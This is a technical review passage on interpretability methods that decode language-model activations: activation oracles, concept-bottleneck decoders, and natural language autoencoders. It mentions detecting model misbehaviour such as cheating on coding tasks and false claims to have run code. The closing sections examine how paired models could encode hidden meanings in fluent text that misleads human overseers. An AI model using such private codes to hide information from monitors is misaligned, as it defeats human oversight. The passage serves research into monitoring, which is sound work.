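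The new questions also have limitations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether the activations plausibly contain an answer without seeing them, so its decision is an educated guess from the text. The chain of thought is also only one of many the model could have written. If the chatbot was weighing two objections and happened to write down the one about the stairs, training penalises an assistant that correctly names the other. The two data changes also overlap, because the new questions come from on-policy text too, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the separate effect of on-policy context prediction hard to measure.

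The Transluce recipe of August 2026 mixes on-policy and off-policy data. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, 37.5% of the mixture is questions about what the model assumes about its user, and another 37.5% is context prediction on ordinary web text. A further 20% is questions about replies the model is about to write without reasoning first, and the last 5% is questions about the next step in its chain of thought. Training runs for 4,500 steps of 64 examples each. The total of 288,000 examples is less than a third of what Karvonen and colleagues used.

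The response-prediction questions have labels that are among the most concrete. In one item from a test set built on the same data, the user asks for a dad joke, and the question is how the reply will begin. The options include a greeting, a preamble and the joke's opening line. Researchers find the right answer by having the model reply several times, and in this case it starts directly with the joke. Repeated sampling also avoids the two objections, because it shows what the model usually does.

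*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also tested whether training on its own data would produce a better oracle. Half of this data consists of questions about what the model will do. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads five sampled replies to a prompt and writes questions whose answers should fit at least four of them. The other half resembles the hidden-instruction method. The model is told to adopt a trait, such as exaggerated Victorian formality, and the questions are about its reply, for instance whether it did what the user wanted.

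The oracle trained on this data had a mean AUROC of 0.817 on the five misbehaviour tests, compared with 0.849 for the one trained on the Transluce mixture. It was better at detecting cheating on coding tasks (0.950 versus 0.808), but that test has only 40 items, so the gain is uncertain. It was worse on the other four tests, especially at detecting false claims to be human or to have run code (0.712 versus 0.856).

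Two possible reasons for the lower average are the absence of context prediction and noisy labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the trait questions for five replies at once and sometimes mixed up the replies. In 15.2% of those examples, the answer quotes a passage of at least 25 characters that appears in another of the five replies but not in the one it should describe. The same data worked very well for the observer, the separate role that reads the conversation itself. The observer may cope better with such errors because it can compare each answer with the actual reply, but nobody has tested this.

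### Two ways to give the right answer

The second model could learn to answer "Like a pirate" by finding the part of the activations that makes the subject model talk like one, or by reconstructing the text the subject model read and answering from that. Both strategies produce the same answer and therefore the same loss, so training favours whichever is easier to learn. When questions are about hidden instructions, film reviews or earlier tokens, the text determines the correct answer, so reconstructing enough of it always works.

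This ambiguity remains in SynthSys, even though its labels depend on the subject model's behaviour. The filter keeps only conversations in which the subject's replies match the instruction, so the belief shown in those replies is always the same as the fact in the instruction. An assistant can therefore be right every time by recovering "exercises monthly" from traces of the instruction, without learning whether the subject relied on that fact.

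Choi and colleagues tested their assistant on real conversations where a user's gender and the subject model's assumption about it could differ. The assistant's answers matched the assumption more often than the user's actual gender. This is good evidence that the assistant does more than infer facts about people, but it doesn't show that it read the assumption in the activations. The assistant began as a copy of the subject model, so if it reconstructed the conversation, it would probably make the same wrong assumptions.

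The same problem limits on-policy labels. They make it harder to answer as an outside reader would, because the answer depends on what this particular model writes next. But a copy of the model that has recovered the text from the activations can estimate what it would write itself. Training the second model to read the subject's internal state directly, rather than make this estimate, would require examples in which that state differs from what the text would normally produce, for instance because a researcher has altered the activations partway through. None of the mixtures described here includes such examples.

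## Passing the activation through a short list of concepts

The assistants described so far receive whole activations, so nobody can tell which of the 4,096 numbers at each position an answer depended on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) splits the assistant into two parts. An *encoder* turns each activation into a list of 16 concepts, each with a strength. A *decoder*, which is a language model, receives this list instead of the whole activation and uses it to answer questions. A person can inspect the same list to look for what the answer was based on.

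The idea comes from *concept bottleneck models*. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that make predictions through intermediate concepts, ideally ones people can understand. A model that identifies birds might first score the wing colour and beak shape in a photograph, then name the species from those scores alone. In the original version, people chose the concepts and labelled examples of each. Huang and colleagues instead learn the concepts during training, and use the bottleneck to study a separate model.

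### From an activation to a list

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts. For an activation $a$, it computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction for one concept. Multiplying it by the activation gives the concept's score, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The bias $b$ raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount. This step is the same as running 32,768 probes at once, except that nobody chose what they should detect. TopK then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ supplies a second vector for each concept, and the encoder adds up the vectors of the concepts that were kept, each multiplied by its score.

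Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $a = (3, 1)$, and the dictionary has four concepts. Let $k = 2$ and the bias be zero.

| Concept | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Children | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Recommending | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Weather | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0 |

The list for this position is "hotels, 3; recommending, 2.6". At the start of training, each concept's second vector is the same as its direction, so the encoder outputs 3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08). This differs from the original activation, and training doesn't push the output to match it. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure, but it is trained to reconstruct its input.

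The subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the decoder is a copy of it with a LoRA adapter. The encoder reads activations at layer 15. The resulting vectors enter the decoder at layer 0 as soft tokens, followed by the question in ordinary text. The encoder handles each position separately, so the hotel prompt's dozen tokens would produce a dozen lists, with up to 192 entries in total.

### Why the encoder gets no question and the decoder no activation

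The encoder does not receive the question, so it does best by choosing concepts that are useful for many questions. If it did receive the question, a powerful enough encoder could work out the answer and pass it on in code, for example by activating concept 1 for "yes" and concept 2 for "no". The decoder would then answer correctly, but the list would describe only the answer.

The decoder must not receive the raw activation along with the list, because it could then answer without using the list, and inspecting the list would not show where the answer came from. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such a route around the concepts a bypass. Designers have a reason to add one, since predictions from the concepts alone can be much less accurate.

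These two restrictions control only the information that comes from the subject's activations. The decoder is still a full language model, so it can add details that usually go with the concepts on the list. Given "hotels" and "recommending", it might well mention a swimming pool.

### How much fits through the bottleneck

A list of 16 concepts sounds very restrictive, but there are an enormous number of possible lists. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can carry up to

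$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{16} \approx 196 \text{ bits}$$

at each position. For comparison, Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify one of them. A single list could in principle spell out eleven tokens exactly.

The strengths add at most 256 bits if the software stores each one in 16 bits, which brings the total to about 450. The full activation, stored the same way, takes 65,536 bits, so the bottleneck makes the description roughly 145 times smaller. A person who reads only the concept names misses the strengths, which can hold more than half of the description's information.

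In the small example, the strengths carry information that the list seems to leave out. TopK removed "children", which had a score of 1, but anyone who knows the directions can recover that score from the strengths that remain. The "hotels" strength gives the activation's first number, 3. The "recommending" strength of 2.6 is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, so the second number must be 1, which is the score for "children". In the real encoder, 16 strengths can't determine 4,096 numbers, so most of the activation is lost. Still, the strengths of the listed concepts may carry some information about a concept that is missing from the list.

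These figures are upper limits. A linear encoder is unlikely to learn a nearly efficient code, and the decoder would have to learn to decode it. Even so, the bottleneck is wide enough that its size alone does not rule out text inversion, the recovery of the subject's input. In training, the subject processes 32 tokens and the encoder passes on 16 lists, which have enough capacity to encode those 32 tokens several times over.

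### Learning the concepts from web text

The encoder and decoder first train together on ordinary web pages. Software takes a passage and divides it into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The subject model processes the prefix and the middle, and the encoder converts its activations at the 16 middle tokens into lists. The decoder then has to predict the suffix one token at a time. With $s_t$ for the $t$-th suffix token and $E(a)$ for the encoder's output, the loss is

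$$L_{\text{next-token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, E(a)\big)$$

This has the same form as the question-answering loss of Pan and colleagues. The part of the suffix that the decoder already has serves as the question, and the next token is the answer. For example, the prefix might introduce a hotel by the sea, the middle might discuss its breakfast, and the suffix might begin "The beach is". The decoder receives no text from the prefix or the middle, so after "The" it can predict "beach" with confidence only if the lists from the middle contain something about the sea, which attention must have brought forward from the prefix.

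Training adjusts both parts to reduce this loss, so the encoder learns to select whatever helps the decoder most. No one has to write questions or labels. Huang and colleagues trained on up to 144 million tokens, counting only those that pass through the encoder. For most of their later experiments, they used the version trained on 72 million tokens, or about 4.5 million passages.

Huang and colleagues describe the aim as predicting the subject model's behaviour, but in this stage they train the decoder to predict the actual text of web pages. The two often agree because language models predict web text well. When they instead trained the decoder to match the subject's own predictions, the results were similar but slightly worse, and the concepts' interpretability appeared to stop improving sooner. *Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises a weakness of web text in the training of Activation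 Oracles that also affects this method. An encoder can reduce its loss a good deal by passing on the topic and wording of the passage, and the bottleneck has room for both.

### Concepts that stop firing

During long training runs, many concepts stop appearing in any list. In the run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third did. This happens because TopK sets the score of every concept outside the top 16 to zero. Those concepts then have no effect on the decoder's prediction, so the loss provides no gradient for improving them. A concept that scores too low on every activation therefore cannot recover.

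To revive these concepts, Huang and colleagues keep track of which ones have not appeared in any list during the last million tokens. For each activation, they take the 500 inactive concepts that come closest to firing and add a second loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500}\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a$$

Here $I$ is the set of 500 concepts, $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The loss falls as each $w_i \cdot a$ rises, so each training step adds a small multiple of the activation to these directions, and these additions accumulate. In the earlier example, "children" had the direction (0, 1) and scored 1. If two steps each add a tenth of the activation (3, 1), far more than real steps would, its direction becomes (0.6, 1.2) and its score rises to 3. "Children" then ranks ahead of "recommending" and returns to the list, where the main loss can adjust its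 direction again.

With this addition, more than 90% of concepts stayed active in the 72-million-token run. Rescaling all the directions to the same length before TopK did not solve the problem, and neither did starting with many active concepts and gradually reducing their number.

Overall, the second loss improved the concepts' interpretability scores and helped them cover more of the properties that Huang and colleagues looked for. Without it, the scores stopped improving between 36 and 72 million tokens. Reviving a concept might still blur its meaning, because the concept is pulled towards whatever activations it happened to be near, as "children" was pulled towards hotels.

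### How readable the concepts are

A language model writes a description of each concept, based on the web passages where that concept is strongest. A second model uses only this description to predict how strong the concept is in new passages. The concept's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Huang and colleagues average this score over 400 randomly chosen concepts.

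A dictionary of thousands of clear but nearly identical concepts could score well on this test, so they also measure coverage, using the facts about users in the SynthSys dataset. For each fact, such as whether the user is married, they find the single concept whose strength best separates the two cases, then measure how accurately it separates them on new examples.

When trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, the Predictive Concept Decoder had a higher interpretability score than sparse autoencoders with either 16 or 50 active concepts. With more data, the autoencoder with 50 active concepts overtook it. The autoencoder kept improving, while the Predictive Concept Decoder began to level off between 72 and 144 million tokens. Allowing the Predictive Concept Decoder more active concepts brought little or no improvement.

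To find the cause of the plateau, Huang and colleagues built two designs intermediate between their encoder and a standard sparse autoencoder. Unlike their encoder, a standard sparse autoencoder trains without a learned decoder, rebuilds the activation instead of predicting text, and works on the current tokens instead of future ones. Both intermediate designs rebuild activations but are scored by the effect on the subject model's output probabilities, one at the current tokens and the other at future tokens. Both levelled off like the Predictive Concept Decoder, and their coverage got worse with more data.

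Neither intermediate design has a learned decoder, and one looks only at current tokens, so the plateau requires neither a learned decoder nor looking beyond current tokens. The likely cause is that all three methods train the encoder based on its effect on next-token predictions instead of how closely it rebuilds the activation. Huang and colleagues suggest that this prediction goal may be too easy. An encoder needs only part of the information in an activation to predict the next few tokens, and once it captures that part, training provides little further guidance. Rebuilding the activation requires accounting for all 4,096 numbers, which always leaves some detail to capture.

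This plateau is a problem for a method whose main attraction is that it should improve with more data. It also comes early, since 144 million tokens is a small amount for a language model. Huang and colleagues think that getting past it may require a richer training goal or a better architecture.

### Answering questions through the bottleneck

After pretraining, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer the SynthSys questions about what the subject model assumes about its user. Half of the training examples are still web text, so that the decoder doesn't forget what it learned in pretraining. Freezing the encoder preserves the concepts it has learned and keeps their labels valid, since further training could change what each concept responds to.

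This training leaves out two of the 80 types of fact, gender and age, which are used as a test. The main comparison is with a LatentQA assistant that has the same decoder but receives the full activations. The Predictive Concept Decoder did much worse with little pretraining, but was about as accurate from 36 million tokens onward. So for these questions, a well-trained encoder loses little of the relevant information, even though it discards most of the activation. But the test covers only two attributes, both broad facts that affect much of what a model writes. A room number or an unusual name could be much harder to convey through a short list of concepts.

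Replacing the learned encoder with the best sparse autoencoder gave poor results, even though the decoder had gone through both stages of training with that autoencoder. The autoencoder's concepts were more interpretable, so a dictionary that is easier for people to read can apparently be less useful to a language model. The autoencoder had learned to rebuild activations, and the best concepts for doing that are not necessarily the ones that help a decoder answer questions. In Huang and colleagues' study of artificially inserted ideas, a standard sparse autoencoder surfaced more relevant concepts, and they say such autoencoders may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations directly.

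They also removed the bottleneck after training and gave the decoder the raw activations, which it had never received before. On the questions about gender and age, this improved accuracy for the version pretrained on 18 million tokens but reduced it at 36 and 72 million. This is probably because the early encoder loses so much information that the decoder does better even with unfamiliar input, while the later encoder keeps enough that the unfamiliarity hurts accuracy more than the extra information helps.

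On harder tasks, the bottleneck still hurt performance. In one of the paper's jailbreak tests, removing it more than tripled the decoder's score. Without the bottleneck, the design is the same as LatentQA, but on average it did better than an assistant trained as LatentQA from the start on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that learning from sparse lists forces the decoder to attend to finer details. If so, some of the benefit of training with the bottleneck remains after it is removed. But a user who removes it to get the most accurate answers may lose the list of concepts meant to explain them.

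*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) gives some idea of what a list of concepts tends to lose. It describes a language model, Qwen-MLC, that has to predict words through a layer of concepts. Qwen-MLC did worse overall than a matching model without that layer. It was better at choosing auxiliary verbs, such as "will" or "have", but clearly worse at choosing main verbs. The concepts seemed to preserve grammar better than exact words. This is only suggestive because the set-up is quite different, but with a similar loss in the hotel example, the decoder would receive the information that the chatbot is about to recommend a hotel, but not that the hotel is the Aurora.

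### The case for a bottleneck

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Some want to reverse-engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team turned away from that goal. The team now works on specific problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on test tasks.

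Huang and colleagues propose a third approach, which they call *end-to-end interpretability*. Researchers choose a task that an assistant can do well only by learning something about the subject model's internals, and train an assistant on as many examples as they can produce. For example, they suggest giving an assistant a description of a behaviour and training it to find the neurons that produce it. Researchers would switch off the neurons it chose and reward it if that behaviour changed and other behaviours didn't. The assistant might eventually understand the subject model far better than any person does. The concept bottleneck is a way to put some of that understanding into a form that people can examine.

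On this view, sparse lists are useful because people can inspect them. Huang and colleagues regard the encoder as a helper that chooses concepts to suit its reader, and they don't claim that a model stores its thoughts as a few active directions. If the reader were a person, the concepts would be clear to people by design. In their experiments, though, the reader is a language model, which they call a very rough proxy for a human.

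They also argue that an assistant that succeeds at such a task must have learned something true about the subject's internal structure. This is plausible for the neuron task, because the text of a conversation doesn't determine the effect of switching off a neuron. It is much less convincing for the task they used, because an assistant can predict web text well by recovering the text that came before it. The argument for end-to-end training therefore depends heavily on the choice of task.

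Karvonen and colleagues accept a reader that can't be inspected in this way. They describe Activation Oracles as trading an understanding of mechanisms for "black-box interpretability", in which activations go in and an answer comes out. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't let researchers trace an answer to a mechanism, test a hypothesis with a targeted change, or build up knowledge of how the model works. In return, non-specialists can use the tool, and it can handle many tasks.

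An opaque reader is good enough when there is another way to check its answer. If the assistant predicts that the chatbot will recommend the Aurora, researchers can check by letting the chatbot reply. The bottleneck would be most useful for questions that can't be checked this way, such as why the chatbot chose that hotel. Activation Oracles often give an answer even when they have little basis for it, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. A list of concepts could expose some of these guesses. If the assistant said that the chatbot was worried about the hotel's stairs, but no concept at any position had to do with stairs, safety or access, researchers would have good reason to doubt that answer.

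But the bottleneck restores only part of what Karvonen and colleagues gave up. It shows which concepts went into the decoder, but the decoder is a 32-layer language model as opaque as an Activation Oracle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design, where the score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of concept strengths. If a concept has strength 2 and its weight for the word "hotel" is 1.5, it adds 3 to the score for "hotel". This calculation isn't possible in a Predictive Concept Decoder, because the concepts interact through 32 layers and any of them could have mattered a lot or not at all.

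### What the label "Jeff" explains

Tracing a prediction to a small set of concepts and inspecting each one can be difficult, although Huang and colleagues say anyone can do it. In one of their examples, a hidden instruction implies that the user is male, and the user asks about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The encoder receives activations only from the user's question. Huang and colleagues list two of the active concepts as relevant to the user's gender. One is labeled "the token 'Jeff' when it is part of names or geographical references" and the other is about the name "Luis", but neither name occurs in the conversation.

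Someone who already knows that the answer is "male" can see the connection. Someone who had only the list might just as easily conclude that the text mentioned a man called Jeff, or a town named after one. The question has roughly ten tokens, so the full lists could have about 160 entries, and the paper shows two that fit the answer. The labels are more helpful in a similar example with a female user. One is about the word "gender", and the other is about words like "her", "girl" and "she", but also "synth".

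The "Jeff" label has several possible explanations. The concept may represent something close to "male", in which case the label is too narrow. The labelling model looks only at the passages where a concept is strongest, and those might be full of people named Jeff even if the concept fires weakly for men in general. Or the concept may be about names, and the decoder may have learned that names like this usually belong to men. A third possibility is that the decoder based its answer on other concepts and these two made no difference.

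Research on concept bottleneck models calls this kind of problem *leakage*. A concept leaks when it carries information that doesn't belong to its stated meaning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* expresses one form of it as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's version of it, and $Y$ is the answer to be predicted. For example, if $C_i$ is "the text contains the name Jeff", it is false for almost every conversation, so it provides almost no information about users' genders. If the strength of the "Jeff" concept still helps the decoder identify male users in general, the extra information has leaked.

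*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage can occur even when a model detects its concepts accurately. It measures leakage by comparing how well the model's concepts and the correct concept labels each predict the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison using mutual information. Neither measure transfers directly to a Predictive Concept Decoder, whose concepts have no correct labels because they are learned in training and named afterwards by a language model. Researchers could adapt the idea by giving a person or another model only the labels and strengths and asking for the answer. The more accurate the decoder is than this reader, the more it probably relies on information that the labels don't convey.

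A table from the paper's study of artificially inserted ideas gives more examples of labels. For denim, one of the concepts nearest to the inserted direction has a clearly relevant label, about the words "jeans" and "denim". For betrayal, the table lists a concept about the words "functionality" and "features" on web forums, and for dogs, one about the characters "(s" in expressions like "Color(s)". The table shows random examples from each of three grades of relevance, so readers can't tell from it how common the poor ones are. Some labels are also too broad to support a specific conclusion. For example, the label that Huang and colleagues use to explain why the model refuses harmful requests covers full stops, legal contexts and references to future events.

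Deleting concepts would be a better way to trace an answer than reading their labels. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports a test of this kind on Qwen-MLC, in which changing selected concepts had a large effect on the score of the correct word, while random changes of the same size had little effect. For the hormone question, one could set the "Jeff" and "Luis" concepts to zero, ask the decoder again, and compare the result with that of deleting two other concepts of similar strength. If only the first deletion changed the answer, the decoder must have been using those concepts. This would explain the decoder's answer, but testing whether the subject model used the same information to decide how to treat the user would require changing the subject model.

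Even perfect labels would leave out how the concepts relate to one another. Suppose the operator wants the chatbot to recommend the Aurora and the customer would prefer the Bela Vista. The list might contain "operator", "customer", "Aurora", "Bela Vista" and "preference", and it could be the same if their preferences were reversed. A dictionary could include a separate concept for "the operator prefers the Aurora", but it can't have one for every combination. Huang and colleagues propose that future encoders also represent relations between concepts, for instance as propositions.

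## Passing the activation through a written description

A sentence can state the relations that a list of concepts leaves out, such as who prefers which hotel, and people can read it without a separate set of labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which uses ordinary English as the bottleneck.

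An NLA is a pair of models. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives those paragraphs, but not the activation or the subject's text, and tries to rebuild the activation. Training brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

### From a vector to text and back

Both models start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector in four or five snippets. The activation is scaled to a fixed length and replaces a placeholder's vector at layer 0. In the open models, the scaled activation is much longer than an ordinary token's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can interpret it.

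For the activation at the hotel prompt's final question mark, the verbalizer might write: "Request for a family hotel in Porto. An earlier instruction favours the Aurora. A recommendation comes next." The reconstructor has only the subject's layers up to the read layer. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its vector at the last token into the reconstruction. The read layer was about two-thirds of the way through the Claude models in the main evaluations.

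A description can be almost 500 tokens long, so at 17 bits per token it can hold up to about 8,500 bits. Readable English uses only a fraction of this capacity, but a description can still hold much more information than a list of 16 concepts, which is limited to about 450 bits.

Question-answering assistants, such as those of Karvonen and colleagues, need training examples with known answers. An NLA's main training needs no such labels, because the activation itself is the correct answer. An NLA also doesn't need anyone to think of a question, which helped when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an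 assistant asked whether the user is Russian might just guess.

The drawback is that a researcher can't ask a follow-up question, and the description may leave out what they want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to fix this by training Opus 4.6 verbalizers further on Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions. The resulting assistants did better than a copy of Opus trained only on the questions. But a simpler first step, training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation, often worked as well and took less compute.

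### Fraction of variance explained

Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for its description and $R(z)$ for the reconstruction. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Software scales every activation to length 1 first, so the description doesn't have to convey the length. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$. They report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

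$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than the average guess, and an FVE of 1 means it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

The FVE formula compares vectors and doesn't check statements, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true. Suppose the topic of the text accounts for 0.35 of the 0.50, and everything else, including the name of the hotel, for the other 0.15. A description that conveys only the topic leaves an error of 0.15, so it gets an FVE of 0.70. It could contain one true statement about the topic and nine false details that the reconstructor has learned to ignore. A description containing only true statements, such as "this text is in English", could get an FVE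 near 0.

FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different subject models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it did best on four of the five tests Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to measure how informative the descriptions were.

### A warm start on Claude's summaries

Training unmodified copies of the subject was unstable because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when it received a vector from a later layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with ordinary supervised training. They cut passages of text at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a summary of each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

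The summaries serve as labels and, like those for the question-answering assistants, are based on the text. Claude is prompted to imagine which features of the passage a language model would use to predict the next word, and the paper acknowledges that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". When a passage about a Korean court intrigue broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary covered the historical style, the sequence of events and the need to complete the dynasty's name. The verbalizer first learns to imitate such guesses, and later training has to correct any that don't fit the activation.

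### Regression for one model, reinforcement learning for the other

After the warm start, the two models train together. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector.

The reconstructor learns by regression. A small change to any of its weights moves the output vector slightly, so training can adjust the weights directly, as it does for a question-answering assistant.

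This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the text it writes. A small change to a weight might raise the probability of "Porto" from 0.40 to 0.41, but the verbalizer still writes either "Porto" or another word. The software can't pass the error back through that choice as it would through a sum or a multiplication. Reinforcement learning works here because it needs only a score for each finished text. If four descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, training makes the first more likely because its error is below the average of 0.20, and the last less likely because its error is above it.

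The score applies to the whole description, so if the best of the four descriptions names the right city but the wrong hotel, training makes both details more likely. Over many examples, a detail that never helps should lose this advantage, but a harmless one may remain.

Nothing in the loss requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their FVE went up. The main training therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the verbalizer that came out of the warm start. In simplified form, it minimises

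$$\|h - R(z)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_0\big)$$

$p$ stands for the probabilities that the verbalizer now gives to possible texts, and $p_0$ for those it gave after the warm start. The KL divergence is zero when the two are the same and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a garbled phrase would lower the error by 0.02 but raise the penalty by 0.05, training discourages it. The penalty preserves a style of writing but doesn't directly measure whether a description is true.

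FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by a similar amount. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens. But researchers can reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

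The descriptions became more informative during training. The five tests measure whether a description reveals something the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation or the subject of a text. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on classification questions. As the paper acknowledges, a language model that only read the text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are better for tracking an NLA's progress than for showing that it reveals anything new.

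Writing quality got steadily worse over the same period. One cause may be that Anthropic's recipe takes a logarithm of the error when it computes the verbalizer's reward. In informal experiments, leaving out the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

### An independent version

Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. "Cycle-consistent" refers to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should return roughly the original. Chalnev's verbalizer and reconstructor are two LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, and the descriptions are at most 128 tokens long. The warm start trains the verbalizer much like an Activation Oracle, on about 50,000 examples of hidden-instruction questions and predictions of nearby tokens, and uses no summaries by Claude.

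The descriptions often kept the structure of a text but changed its contents. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description of the activation at "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. Even so, the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. When Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, the nearest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

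Simple probes did better at answering particular questions. A probe on the final token's activation classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description. A probe identified the language of a text with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 50.7% using the description, though training on multilingual text raised the latter to 78.5%. When Qwen was about to answer a calculation with a two-digit result, the descriptions never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts, and about half contained its first digit. A probe on the same activations found the first digit every time, so the activations contained information that the verbalizer often left out.

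Chalnev concludes that the training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into an internal state similar to the subject's, whether or not the text describes the activation. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could repeat the original prompt, and a reconstructor that is a copy of the subject would need to do very little beyond processing that prompt to recover the activation.

### What a good reconstruction establishes

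A text that is enough to rebuild an activation describes that activation only if its words carry information about the activation in their ordinary meaning and the statements that help the reconstructor are true. To explain why the model did something, those statements must also describe what the activation does in the computation.

The text does contain information about the activation. The reconstructor gets nothing else that is specific to the activation, so without that information it could do no better than guessing the average activation. Chalnev's 95.7% supports this, as does a test by Denamganaï (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstruction from an activation's own description was closer to that activation than the reconstruction from a description of another conversation.

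However, the information may be little more than the last few words of the subject's text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that reached an FVE of 0.64 from only the last 12 tokens of that text. An NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the usual version, which receives one activation.

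Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a verbalizer can't repeat the whole context when the context is longer than the description. But the 12-token result shows that repeating a small part of it is enough to get most of the FVE. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that a description contains information that isn't in the text.

### Could the two models share a private code?

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could give words meanings that only they share. For example, "formal tone" might stand for hotels and "informal tone" for restaurants. The reconstructions would be good and the English fluent, but a reader would be misled about the tone and wouldn't learn that the activation represented a hotel.

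Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. FVE fell much more when they removed contradictions from the descriptions or condensed them to two or three sentences, but those edits also remove information, so it would be expected to fall with or without a code.

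Denamganaï had another language model reword the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends on word order. One rewording in twenty moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and Denamganaï couldn't tell which ones from the text. The rewording model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the NLA.

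Ordinary training can still produce a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built small NLAs for artificial stories and marketplace scenes, which software generated by filling blanks in a template, so the correct content was known exactly. In all five runs, the pair came to rely on some false statements. Between 53% and 89% of the statements in the affected blanks mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered to a separately trained replacement. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

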